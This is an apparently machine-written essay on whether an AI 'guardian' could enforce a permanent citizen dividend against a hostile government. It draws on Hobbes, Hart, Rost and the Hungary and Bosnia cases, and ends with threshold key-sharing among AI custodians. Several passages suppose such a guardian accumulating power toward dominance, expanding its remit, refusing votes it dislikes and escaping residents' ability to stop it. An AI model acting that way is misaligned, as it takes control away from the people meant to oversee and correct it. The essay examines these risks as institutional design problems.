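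If the guardian had to divide every penalty equally among residents, it couldn't use fines to buy chips or weapons. But a $50bn fine would hurt the government just as much if residents received the money, so the guardian could still threaten a fine to demand something unrelated to its purpose. In a country of 10 million people, each resident would get $5,000 even if the accusation behind the fine were false, which would make residents poor judges of whether it was fair. Other penalties, such as a blackout or a debt default, mostly destroy wealth, leaving little to distribute.

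A narrow trigger seems to be the best answer to the concession argument. The founders could allow a penalty only if, say, fewer than 99 percent of residents on the list had received $833 by the fifth of the month. The guardian then couldn't punish the government directly for leaving a rival company open. But if the guardian ran the payment system, it could threaten to make June's payments fail and blame the government, and it would have the whole $120bn threat back. To prevent this, somebody else would have to run the payments or check why they failed. The government could also exploit the rule by paying $833 on time and taxing back $800.

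An expiry date would limit how long misuse could last, but the power could still spread beyond its original purpose before then. In 1994 judges appointed Kenneth Starr as independent counsel to investigate a property deal involving President Bill Clinton. With official approval, his inquiry spread to other subjects and led to Clinton's impeachment over statements about an affair. By 1999 Congress no longer trusted the power given to independent counsels, and it could end that power simply by letting the law behind their appointments expire.

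A guardian whose powers expire might use them to secure its own renewal, and a hostile government might wait for them to lapse. Waiting is easier for a secure government than for an insecure one, so expiry dates favour a patient government. Founders could reduce this problem by letting the coercive powers expire but making the trust that owns the fund permanent.

### Ranking the four kinds of power

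Of the powers the guardian might have, force seems the easiest to turn to other ends and fixed code the hardest.

| Rank | Power | How it could serve another purpose | What limits this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Force | Armed machines can seize the fund, the central bank or the computers | Threats win little willing cooperation, and few people believe a threat of war over a small demand |
| 2 | Currency | The issuer can pay for anything with new money, or cut a ministry off from payments | Heavy issue destroys the money's value, and people can slowly move to another currency |
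| 3 | Assets | The manager can buy influence, hire people or threaten to sell shares | Sellers must be willing, and a trust can fix who receives the income |
| 4 | Code | Whoever can upgrade the program or supply its data can redirect the money | An immutable contract makes only the transfers its authors wrote |

The order in the middle of this ranking depends on how much discretion the guardian has. A manager free to spend $2.5tn as it liked could hire an army, and would be far more dangerous than a central bank that could issue only a fixed amount of money each year. If the whole fund were held in an upgradeable contract, one dishonest programmer among those able to change the code could misuse the money.

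The ranking is more certain at its two ends, and these pose a problem for the founders. Force is the only power that clearly works against a self-sufficient state, and it is also the easiest to misuse. An immutable contract is hard to misuse, but it can't stop the police from entering a data centre.

Assets held abroad under a fixed payout rule partly avoid this trade-off. They protect the dividend mainly by keeping B small, which gives the guardian very little power to threaten anyone in support of other demands. The founders can therefore limit misuse by putting as much of the fund as possible beyond the government's reach before they give the guardian any means of punishment. They would still need a threat to protect the farms, power stations and data centres that can't leave the country, and the guardian could use that threat for other purposes.

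## The argument that a binding enforcer is the new sovereign

A guardian strong enough to protect those farms and power stations could make the government do things it doesn't want to. Governments do this to everyone else, so a body that can do it to a government starts to look like the real ruler. Thomas Hobbes made a general argument of this kind in *Leviathan* (1651; Jonathan Bennett's modernised text, 2007). According to Michael Green's Pomona College teaching notes, *Hobbes on sovereignty*, Hobbes blamed the English Civil War partly on people who wanted an effective king but also wanted to limit his power to tax them.

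### Hobbes's regress

In chapter 29 Hobbes lists beliefs that he thinks destroy states. One is the belief that the sovereign must obey the civil laws. Spelled out, his argument against it has four steps:

1. A ruler is subject to a law only if somebody else can judge whether the ruler has broken it and punish the ruler for doing so.
2. Whoever can judge and punish a ruler is above that ruler, and is therefore the real sovereign.
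3. If this new sovereign is also subject to law, a third body must be able to judge and punish it, then a fourth, and so on.
4. No state can have an endless series of judges, so the series either stops at somebody whom no law binds or the state falls apart.

Suppose the founders want a law about the dividend to bind the government. By step 1, they need a guardian that can rule that a payment was short and impose a penalty, and by step 2, that guardian is now the sovereign. The founders could appoint inspectors who can switch it off, but then the inspectors make the final decision on the dividend, and a hostile government only has to take over the inspectorate. If the founders appoint nobody, the guardian can break its promise just as the government could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the same dilemma. A higher authority with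 limits is open to the same challenge as the government, and one without limits only relocates absolute sovereignty.

Hobbes thought people needed a final judge. If a ruler and his subjects disagree about whether he has broken his promise, and nobody has authority over both, they have to fight. Walsh (2022) cites the philosopher Jean Hampton for a fuller account, in which people interpret the limits on a ruler in their own interest and nobody can settle the resulting disputes peacefully. A government might claim, for instance, that housing vouchers count towards the $10,000.

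Hobbes also warned that even a small limit on a king's power is dangerous. If a king accepts less power than he needs, he will look unjust when he later takes back the rest, and foreign states will support the subjects who resist him because they gain from a weaker neighbour. A foreign state hosting the guardian might protect it for the same reason.

### Austin and Schmitt

The English legal philosopher John Austin built the argument into his definition of a sovereign. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he describes laws as a sovereign's commands, backed by threats of punishment. The sovereign is the person or group that most of society habitually obeys and that doesn't habitually obey anyone else. No law can therefore limit a sovereign, since a ruler with a legal duty would be under somebody else's command. Austin would have regarded a parliament's promise of a permanent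 dividend as a moral commitment that only public opinion could enforce.

Under his definition, a country whose guardian enforces only the dividend would have no sovereign. The government wouldn't be sovereign, because it habitually obeys the guardian about payments. The guardian wouldn't be sovereign either, because most residents obey the government about nearly everything. Yet the country might have working courts and plenty of law, which suggests that the definition is at fault.

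Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, thought that ordinary government hides who really rules. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defines the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can declare an emergency and suspend the normal rules to deal with it. If an enemy invaded, for example, the government might want to stop the dividend for six months to pay for defence. A hostile government could invent an invasion if it had the power to decide what counts as an emergency, but giving that power to the guardian would let it prevent the country from defending itself.

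The founders could make this decision less important, for example by letting any government cut payments by a quarter for up to three months in every five years without giving a reason. A false emergency would then gain the government only about $6bn. Schmitt could fairly reply that a real war may cost far more, and that somebody would have to decide whether to cut payments further.

But whoever decides that an emergency exists needn't be the person who gains power from it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The office later failed badly, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Rost cites Ferejohn and Pasquino, who argue that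 constitutions of this type are better at handing over emergency power than at getting it back.

### Hart's reply to step 1

H. L. A. Hart attacked Austin's theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), and his objection also counts against Hobbes's first step. Hart argued that legal limits on a legislature are usually "disabilities" built into the rules for making law, and that no superior has to command them. If a will needs two witnesses and has only one, it has no legal effect, but nobody punishes the person who wrote it. Similarly, if a constitution requires a two-thirds vote to end the dividend, a repeal that gets 55 percent does not become law, but no crime has been committed.

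The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* defines this kind of power as the ability to change rights and duties. A legislature can lack that ability even if no one has authority over it.

Somebody still has to treat the failed repeal as invalid. Hart answers that officials share a standard for identifying valid law, the "rule of recognition". An essay on a King's College London blog says this rule depends on acceptance by the officials who apply the law, while the public may just go along with it. The series of judges therefore ends in a practice that many people share, so no single person has to stand above the law.

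This seems to defeat the regress in law, but it does much less to stop a government that ignores the law. If the treasury, the banks and the police all treat the invalid repeal as valid, the payments stop. Green's notes make a similar distinction in Hobbes's terms. When Parliament's side captured King Charles I, he remained sovereign by right, but the army was sovereign in fact. Hart shows how the founders could give residents a legal right to the dividend that no ordinary majority could remove, but whether they get the money depends on the binding condition, which concerns actual power. In a state whose officials are AI systems, the government might change the rule of recognition with a software update.

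So step 1 is wrong about legal authority but nearly right about a government willing to break the law. Even then, voters or lenders acting together can impose the penalty, and none of them has to be the government's superior.

### Hampton and the people as final judge

Hobbes lets subjects resist a ruler who threatens their lives, and thinks their duty to obey ends when the ruler stops protecting them. According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), Hampton argued that this right of self-defence is incompatible with the absolute sovereignty Hobbes defends. She also found a fallback position in his writings, in which the ruler is the people's agent with limited power, and the people are the final judges of whether the ruler has done the job.

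If a government stopped the only income of residents without wages, it would endanger their lives, so even Hobbes might allow them to resist it.

One objection is that if each subject decides whether the ruler's protection is good enough, it isn't clear that Hobbes's subjects have ever left the lawless condition they were trying to escape. Hobbes's contemporary Bishop Bramhall called *Leviathan* a "Rebell's Catechism". In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's 1986 book on Hobbes, Zenzinger finds Hampton's reading interesting but thinks it leaves another problem unsolved, because some people are too short-sighted to cooperate.

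Hampton's answer fits most actual governments better than Hobbes's, since rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse to serve them. She later made a similar point in criticizing Hart, arguing that citizens do more than go along with officials, because elections let them change both the officials and the way laws are made.

A guardian could escape this control. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if loyal AI systems did all the essential work of an institution, the population could not seriously harm it by inaction. Residents would then formally be the guardian's principals but could not control it. For Hampton's solution to work, residents would need a practical way to stop the guardian, such as human operators who could refuse to renew its access to the fund.

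A different objection to step 3 is that two bodies might judge each other without a third above them. *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* argues that complex systems such as the US government may escape the regress if definite rules govern them.

### Final say on one matter

Step 2 treats anyone who can punish a ruler as the ruler of everything. In *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, Morris describes a sovereign as the unique ruler of a realm, with authority over all of it and no superiors. A guardian that decides only whether June's payment was short doesn't fit this description, because it can't declare war, jail a thief or choose a school syllabus.

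Green lists Hobbes's three marks of sovereignty as control of the military, the ability to raise money and control of religious doctrine. Green thinks a government can do without the third today. In the table, the power to settle other public questions replaces it.

| Type of guardian | Commands armed force | Can raise money | Settles other public questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign trust with a fixed payout | No | Investment income only | No |
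| Issuer of the currency | No | Yes, by creating it | Only through its effect on prices and credit |
| Armed guard of assets at home | On the fund's land | Investment income, unless it uses threats | Not lawfully |
| MacAskill's constitutional AI | Yes | Yes, if it literally runs the country | Yes, wherever the constitution applies |

The first type is far from sovereign, and the last clearly is sovereign. The armed guard is harder to classify, because it has legal authority over one matter but could use the threat of force to win concessions on others.

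Britain's membership of the European Union shows that a body can have the final say on some matters for a long time without gaining it on all matters. For decades, British courts gave European law priority over conflicting Acts of Parliament. Parliament could still end the arrangement, and Britain left in 2020. The founders want something harder to achieve, a guardian whose authority the government cannot take back.

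They would also need somebody other than the guardian to decide what counts as a dividend matter. Rost describes three ways in which a very capable AI's remit could grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first one well, so Rost suggests a rigid constitution. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards because it succeeded, so Rost suggests agreeing crisis rules in advance. Its task might also overlap with others, so Rost suggests an independent judge of boundaries. This judge would be useful even if the guardian were perfectly sincere.

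### Legitimate authority for an AI

A guardian might have no right to its power even if it never exceeded its remit. Rost asks whether an AI far more capable than any human institution could legitimately hold a limited public office. In his scenario, a constitution confines the AI to one domain. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs them to renew its mandate periodically.

Rost tests this arrangement for legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limited scope and resilience. It fails four of the six tests for reasons inherent in the arrangement. Better institutional design might fix the problems of scope and resilience. He thinks legitimacy and domination need new political theory.

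The arrangement would be illegitimate because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons even with full access to them. The objection about domination draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. By this standard, a kind guardian with robots around the capital would still dominate the residents.

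Rost also argues that the usual safeguards would fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still question its governors and eventually replace them. But all such checks depend on overseers who can tell good performance from bad, which they could not do if the AI's abilities were far beyond theirs.

One objection is that Rost has built the result into his method, because he applies tests from democratic theory to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so he hasn't rigged them. This is a fair defence of the tests, but the two worst failures still follow mainly from the assumed gap in ability, and a dividend guardian might not need to be superintelligent. Rost suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results, and any resident can check whether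 $833 arrived. Residents would find it much harder to judge a guardian's long-range forecasts.

The founders have more trouble with Rost's requirement that human institutions be able to override the AI, because they are building the guardian so that the government can't override it. Any override would have to belong to the residents or somebody acting for them.

### Dominance and the binding condition

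*AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that really would be sovereign. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it has "uncontested military and economic dominance" and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. To last for millions of years, it would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival of similar strength or settling space outside its control. They calculate that it could have one AI watch each person all the time. They also think much less control would probably be enough, but they call this judgment more speculative.

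A dividend guardian has an easier task, because it only has to make the government lose more from a breach than it gains. Suppose the fund is abroad and blocking the payments would give a government a political advantage worth only $5bn a year. An expected loss slightly above $5bn a year would deter it. The government could still have the stronger army and a much larger budget, and would win any war with the guardian.

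The promise that the dividend will be permanent makes this harder. Suppose the binding condition has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, perhaps because a host state changes sides or a new government is unusually desperate. The dividend then has a 67 percent chance of lasting 20 years, a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. To give it a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, the founders would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent.

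A guardian meant to pay the dividend forever would therefore have a reason to keep acquiring power. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that an institution could become stable gradually, first securing a few decades and then a few centuries. A guardian might approach dominance just as gradually, without doing anything that looked like a coup. The founders could reduce this danger by asking for less, such as by telling the guardian to accept a 2 percent risk of failure each year or by giving it a mandate for 20 years at a time.

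### Protecting a mistake

A guardian that nobody can overrule creates lock-in, meaning that the people who live under a rule can no longer change it, even if it contains an error. Suppose the founders fix the dividend at $10,000 because they expect the $2.5tn fund to earn 4 percent a year after inflation, but it earns only 2 percent. The fund then starts out earning $50bn a year while paying out $100bn, and it runs out of money in 35 years. If a government tried to cut the dividend to $5,000 to save the fund, the guardian would treat it as hostile and stop it. If the founders had wrongly left some group off their list of residents, the guardian would enforce that exclusion too.

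There are still good reasons to want permanence. Residents may have decided to have children because they trusted the promise. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that people might reasonably want some things, such as basic human rights, to last, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent others from locking in bad values. Rival groups might build an AI together to enforce a compromise that neither would trust the other to keep, which would solve their commitment problem.

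The democratic objection is that later generations never agreed to be bound. If 80 percent of residents in the year 2100 want hospitals instead of cash, the guardian will use their country's wealth to carry out the wishes of people who are mostly dead. Old constitutions have the same fault, but people have sometimes ignored or overthrown constitutions they couldn't amend, and a guardian with enough power would make that impossible.

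This objection is very strong against a guardian that can never change the rule, but weaker if the rule lasts because residents keep choosing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in by how predictable the future has become, and admit that their definition doesn't separate a hasty decision from the settled view of a society that is still free to change its mind. That difference matters more in judging the dividend than how long the dividend lasts.

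### Who controls amendment

As a compromise, they also suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. An AI with the power to suppress a coup could still obey a vote. For example, the founders might instruct the guardian to change or end the dividend if three-fifths of residents approved.

Constitutions vary in how hard they are to change. In the United States, the usual procedure requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-fourths of the states, so 13 states can block an amendment. Canada's general procedure requires two-thirds of the provinces, with at least half the population, while New Zealand's constitution consists almost entirely of ordinary statutes. A high threshold protects the dividend from a temporary majority, but it also lets a minority keep a rule that is emptying the fund. The threshold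 must also apply to changes to the voting rule, or an ordinary majority could lower it first and then abolish the dividend.

Somebody also has to keep the list of voters, count the votes and report the result to the guardian. If the government does this, a hostile one can report a false result. If the guardian does it, it can reject a vote it dislikes, perhaps because it sincerely believes that propaganda misled the voters. Some of the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* for keeping an AI's goals stable could make this worse. They include asking a fresh copy of the original AI to judge difficult cases and keeping the AI away from arguments that might change its values. A guardian built this way might never seriously consider the case for ending the dividend.

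The founders could let an independent commission decide whether three-fifths of residents had voted yes, but Hobbes would then ask who judges the commission. Its power would at least be narrow, since it would decide nothing else. If every polling station published its own count, anyone could add up the counts and check the commission's total. The guardian would still have to accept that total, and if it refused, the residents would need enough power of their own to stop it.

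## Divided sovereignty as a reply

Residents would find it easier to stop the guardian if it only ever had authority over the dividend. The government would have final authority over everything else, and nobody would be supreme over both.

James Madison (1788) defends such a system, the "compound republic" of the United States, in *The Federalist 51*. The people divide their power between the state and federal governments, and each divides its share among separate branches. In *The Federalist 39*, Madison writes that federal authority covers only listed subjects and leaves the states "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over the rest.

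The political scientist Stephen Krasner extends the idea across borders in *Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), proposing that badly governed countries share authority with international organisations or better-governed states. *Governance Failures and Alternatives to Sovereignty* describes such arrangements as giving outsiders a role in "specific aspects of domestic governance on a quasi permanent basis". A guardian abroad with the final say on the dividend would have a similar role.

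Krasner also observes that every major peace treaty since 1648 has compromised somebody's sovereignty, because no higher authority exists to prevent it. But no higher authority protects such a compromise either, so a state can challenge it later.

### Rules about who decides

Two bodies with final authority over different subjects will eventually disagree about which subject a dispute belongs to. If the army requisitions one of the fund's power stations in a war, the government will call this defence and the guardian will call it seizure. Definite rules might let a divided system escape Hobbes's regress, but *Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* notes that whoever has the authority to decide must also have the power to enforce the decision. The founders would therefore need a rule that assigns every dispute to a person or body with that power. Madison wanted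 a federal tribunal to settle disputes over jurisdiction, because otherwise there might be "an appeal to the sword".

Hobbes thought nobody could divide the means of enforcement like this. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* he argues that the main powers of government are useless without each other. Judges need soldiers to carry out their judgments, and soldiers need money. If the guardian held the money and the government held the soldiers, each could stop the other from doing its job.

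Some theorists object to the idea of divided sovereignty itself. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* quotes Hans Morgenthau's view that sovereignty over a territory "cannot reside simultaneously in two different authorities". He may be right about what "sovereignty" means, but the founders could accept a country with no sovereign in his sense, as long as the dividend was paid and the government could do everything else.

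### The EU's money and Hungary

The European Union has no army to send against a member government, but it pays large sums to its poorer members. A law in force since 2021 lets it withhold that money when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. The EU's highest court rejected a challenge to the law from Hungary and Poland, as BusinessNow.mt reports, and so settled who could decide before the EU first used the power.

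In December 2022 the EU's governments suspended €6.3bn in funding for Hungary over corruption and irregularities in public contracts. The EU also blocked other money under separate rules.

| Money | What the EU wanted | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| €6.3bn of cohesion funds, which support poorer regions | 17 rule-of-law measures, mainly against corruption | Hungary permanently lost just over €2bn, and the EU freed €4.2bn in October |
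| €10.2bn of other cohesion funds | More independent courts | The Commission, the EU's executive, released it in December 2023 |
| Up to €10bn of pandemic recovery money | 127 milestones and targets | The Commission found that Hungary had met 126, but hadn't finished its assessment |
| About €2bn of cohesion funds | Changes on asylum, child protection law and academic freedom | Still blocked in September, when Hungary was promising changes by the end of the year |

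Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government made some judicial reforms but never met all the conditions. At the end of 2024 it permanently lost €1.04bn, the first time the EU had enforced such a loss, according to Fortune (2025). A similar sum expired a year later, European Newsroom reports. Telex's *Hungary starts year with loss of more than €1 billion* (2026) quotes the economy minister predicting that the EU would eventually release all the money, but another minister admitting that Hungary would lose some.

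Hungary could also hurt the EU, because some EU decisions need every government's consent. The Commission released the €10.2bn on the eve of a summit at which Hungary planned to link decisions on Ukraine to its frozen funds (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). The Commission said the judicial reform met its conditions, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued. One of the Court of Justice's advisers agreed with the Parliament, reasoning that the reforms had to be in force and working before Hungary got the money (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026). In 2026 Hungary also held up a €90bn loan to Ukraine for two months (Liboreiro, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*, 2026).

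Hungary changed course only after an election. The withheld EU funding had contributed to years of economic stagnation, according to The Independent's *EU legal adviser says billions in funding for Hungary were wrongly released*, and Péter Magyar campaigned on getting it back. He won by a landslide in April 2026. By the end of May his government had a deal to unlock €16.4bn, about 13 percent of Hungary's annual budget according to IntelliNews' *Hungary reaches historic political deal with EC on unlocking €16.4bn* (2026). The government then joined the EU's public prosecutor's office, strengthened its anti-corruption authority and changed its procurement rules. In October the EU's governments ended the funding curbs imposed in 2022, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

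The freeze probably helped Magyar win, though voters had other reasons to want a change after sixteen years. It didn't bind Orbán, presumably because control of the courts and public contracts was worth more to him than the lost funds. Much of L fell on the public, and it reached him only through elections. A guardian that withheld money from a government would have to rely on elections in the same way, and it would hurt people with no other income.

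Still, Hungary didn't seize EU property and the EU didn't try to govern Hungary, even though their dispute was long and bitter and no common superior could command them both by force. The EU's influence did reach well beyond corruption, since Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* lists asylum and child protection among the reasons for the money still blocked in September.

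### Bosnia's High Representative

The Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, gave two outsiders authority inside the country. One was the High Representative, a foreign diplomat who coordinated and monitored the civilian side of the peace. The agreement also made him the final authority on interpreting his own mandate.

By 1997 Bosnia's nationalist parties were blocking most joint decisions. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organisations that oversees the agreement, met in Bonn that December. Without any amendment to the agreement, it endorsed the High Representative's plan to use his power of interpretation to impose laws when the parties couldn't agree and to act against officials who obstructed the peace.

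High Representatives have used these "Bonn powers" hundreds of times. They imposed a citizenship law, a flag and uniform car number plates. The uniform plates made it safer to drive through areas controlled by another ethnic group. In 1999 one High Representative dismissed Nikola Poplašen, the elected president of Republika Srpska, Bosnia's mainly Serb region. In June 2004 another removed about 60 officials in one day, mostly for failing to help catch war crimes suspects.

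In 2006 Bosnia's Constitutional Court held that people dismissed in this way needed some means of challenging the decision. The High Representative replied in an order that he would treat any domestic attempt to review his decisions as an attempt to undermine the peace agreement, so Hobbes would have called him the sovereign.

The other outsider was the governor of the central bank. Under the Dayton constitution, the International Monetary Fund appointed the first governor, who could not be a citizen of Bosnia or a neighbouring state. The bank had to operate as a currency board for six years, and it still operates as one. The governor's remit didn't grow. Peter Nicholl, a New Zealander, ran the bank from 1997 until a Bosnian succeeded him in 2005.

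Founders could copy the limits on the governor, which the High Representative lacked. The constitution defined the governor's task exactly, set a date after which Bosnians could choose the governor themselves, and gave the governor no power to interpret the rest of the peace agreement. The High Representative had a vague task, no end date and the power to decide what the task included. He also faced harder problems, since issuing a currency is much easier than persuading former enemies to govern together.

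The High Representative's power has always depended on force supplied by others. About 60,000 NATO-led troops arrived after Dayton, and a much smaller European force remains. *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* describes a further dilemma for outsiders who want to strengthen the rule of law, because they need help from the officials whose power they are trying to limit. Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, signed laws in 2023 that rejected the High Representative's authority. A Bosnian court enforced the High Representative's decisions by convicting Dodik of defying them, and he lost the presidency in 2025.

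By 2026 the governments behind the office were quarrelling. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced in May that he would leave once he had a successor (Karadza 2026, *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*), though Bosnia still hadn't met the conditions for closing the office. *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (Rathfelder 2026) reports that in June Paris, Berlin and London rejected the American candidate and Washington threatened consequences. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, wrote that after 30 years the office was no longer useful (tportal, *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje*). A guardian whose power came from several foreign states could lose it if those states quarrelled, even if the home government did nothing.

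### The American Civil War

The US Constitution gave Congress some powers and left most others to the states, but it did not settle whether a state could leave. This gap first became dangerous in 1832, when South Carolina declared that federal tariffs had no force within its borders. In March 1833 President Andrew Jackson signed one law authorising force to collect the tariffs and another lowering them, and South Carolina backed down.

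The dispute over slavery was far more serious. Slaveholders claimed nearly four million people as property, with a market value that historians often put above that of all the country's railways and factories combined. Southern politicians wanted slavery to spread into the western territories, and many northerners wanted to keep it out.

In 1857 the Supreme Court, the tribunal Madison had relied on, tried to settle the question in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* by ruling that Congress couldn't ban slavery in the territories. Abraham Lincoln's Republican Party refused to treat the ruling as final. Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, and eleven slave states eventually seceded.

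The outgoing president, James Buchanan, told Congress that states had no right to secede but that the federal government had no power to make them stay. On his view, the government could judge the dispute but couldn't enforce its judgment. The federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, most of them in the West. Lincoln took the opposite view of federal power, and at least 620,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. The Supreme Court held in 1869, four years after the Union's army had won, that secession had been illegal.

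The rules failed partly because they were incomplete and partly because one side or the other rejected the answers they contained. A clause forbidding secession might not have stopped the slaveholders, because the wealth and power they were defending made B enormous. But the system was still divided after the war. States kept their own courts, police and taxes, even though they had lost the argument over secession.

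### A balance between guardian and state

The founders could try to give the guardian and the government different kinds of power, so that each could hurt the other but not replace it. The guardian would control most of the assets, including everything abroad, and the government would control the territory and the people. The government could block payments, arrest the guardian's staff and occupy the fund's farms, but it couldn't access the money in foreign banks. The guardian could withhold foreign income and imported parts, but it couldn't police a city or run a hospital.

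The binding condition gives a lower limit for the guardian's power, since p × L must exceed B. There is also an upper limit. Let C be what it would cost the government to give up something that would let the guardian replace it, such as control of the police. As the earlier discussion of concessions showed, a guardian can obtain both the dividend and the concession if p × L is greater than B + C. The balance therefore needs

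B < p × L < B + C.

Suppose 60 percent of the $2.5tn fund is abroad, so a government that stopped the dividend would gain only the $40bn a year that the assets at home earn. If losing control of the police would cost the government $150bn a year, the guardian's expected penalty has to lie between $40bn and $190bn a year. At $60bn, the guardian could still extract small favours if they cost the government less than $20bn a year in total.

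A position near the bottom of the range gives the guardian the least scope to abuse its power, but leaves little margin for error. If a host state handed over the foreign assets, the government's gain would rise to $100bn a year, and a $60bn penalty would no longer bind it.

### What fast progress in AI could do

AI could quickly move the guardian's penalty outside this range, even though the range looks wide. If the guardian got better at finding ways to hurt the government and its $60bn penalty doubled every year, the penalty would pass $190bn after about 20 months. If the government's own AI learned to make the imported parts and the penalty halved every year, the penalty would fall below $40bn in about seven months. Both sides might improve at the same rate, but the founders couldn't count on it. A guardian with fixed weights would tend to fall behind the government's newer systems, while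 one that kept learning could outgrow its limits.

Madison's balance changed slowly because it depended on how many people could fight. In *The Federalist 46* he estimated that the country could support a federal army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face a militia of nearly half a million. That ratio wouldn't limit a government that could manufacture soldiers, or an armed guardian.

A side that expects the balance of power to shift against it also has a reason to attack before that happens. James Fearon explained this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) as a commitment problem. Suppose the government has a 60 percent chance of capturing the $1tn of assets at home if it attacks this year, but only a 30 percent chance next year, because the guardian is improving its defences. An attack costs $100bn. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × $1,000bn − $100bn = $500bn to the government,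 and attacking next year is worth $200bn.

The guardian could offer to pay the government $550bn next year to keep the peace. But by then a little over $200bn would be enough to prevent an attack, so the government has no good reason to believe the larger offer. Residents had the same problem with the government's promises, which is why the founders built the guardian.

The founders could ask an outside body to adjust the guardian's powers every few years, as arms-control treaties limit missiles. But AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and either side could improve a lot between inspections.

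### How long such a balance can last

Hobbes would say that these arrangements work only until a serious conflict arises. *Could a system of divided and limited government* (2008), a blog post on Hobbes, accepts that experience has proved him wrong and that mixed systems can govern. But it asks whether he was right that they are less stable, since the American system fell into civil war in under a hundred years.

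The Civil War is strong evidence for Hobbes's answer. The dispute between Hungary and the EU doesn't refute it, because neither side's survival was at stake and the EU had no army to use. Bosnia doesn't refute it either, because foreign troops kept the peace there for years and the High Representative could overrule everyone else.

But undivided rule has a poor record too. In the years around the American war, the Taiping rebellion killed perhaps 20 million people in China, whose emperor had no legal equal. A commenter on the blog post points out that people under a single sovereign can still fight over who the next one will be. Hobbes's claim is also hard to test, because if a balance survives a conflict, as the American one did in 1833, he can say the conflict wasn't serious enough.

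What people accept as fair also affects how long a balance lasts. Cohen, in *Getting past Hobbes*, argues that shared public norms can hold a political order together without a Hobbesian authority. Orbán left office after he lost the election, but the southern states wouldn't accept Lincoln's victory. If the main parties agreed that residents were entitled to the dividend, a guardian's balance would probably last longer, and the guardian would need a smaller penalty.

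An agreed way out could also help. The EU's treaties include a procedure for leaving, which Britain used peacefully. The founders could let residents vote to end the guardian's role and send the $1.5tn held abroad directly to residents. The government would get none of it, so a hostile one would have less reason to campaign to end the guardian's role. But each resident would receive $150,000, which might tempt people to give up a permanent dividend for the cash. Paying it out over 30 years would reduce that temptation.

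## Splitting the task among several AI custodians

A balance between government and guardian fails if the government captures the guardian, because the government then holds both kinds of power. The founders could make capture harder by dividing the guardian's work among several AI systems, none of which could release the money alone.

### Any three of five

In a threshold scheme, any k of n holders must agree before an action can take place. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to do this for a secret number, such as the key to an account. With five custodians and a threshold of three, it works as follows:

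1. Treat the key as a number, say 7, and choose a random curve that has this height at x = 0, such as q(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².
2. Give each custodian one point on the curve. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the heights are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.
3. When three custodians combine their points, only one curve of this type fits, and its height at x = 0 is the key.

Two custodians can't work out the key, because for every possible key there is a curve through their two points. Real keys are much longer, and Shamir's scheme uses remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes all the possible keys equally likely. Physical locks would be much less practical. To let any six of eleven scientists open a cabinet, its owner would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

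If a key is split into five pieces and any three can rebuild it, the key survives the loss of two pieces, and a thief who then copies two of the remaining three learns nothing about it. In Shamir's scheme, someone has to put the pieces together to use the key. He imagined a company device that temporarily rebuilds the key from three executives' cards, signs a cheque and destroys the key. A government that had tampered with such a device could keep a copy. Newer methods let holders sign jointly without assembling the key, but they provide no way to check whether the holders had a good reason to sign, or to make a bank honour the signature.

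### Agreeing on what happened

Before the custodians act, they have to agree on whether June's payment was short. A captured custodian could tell one colleague that it was short and another that it was complete. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that if members can lie about what others told them, a group with f faulty members needs at least 3f + 1 members to guarantee agreement.

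Three custodians can't cope with one liar among them. Suppose custodian A checks the payments and tells B that June's payment was short, but C claims that A reported it complete. B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave them different reports. B has to act on A's report in case A is honest. C has to do the same, so a lying A can make B and C act on opposite reports. With a fourth custodian, B, C and D can compare what each heard from A and follow the majority.

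Five custodians can therefore cope with one liar, but coping with two takes seven. The key is easier to protect, since it stays safe even if two of five custodians are captured.

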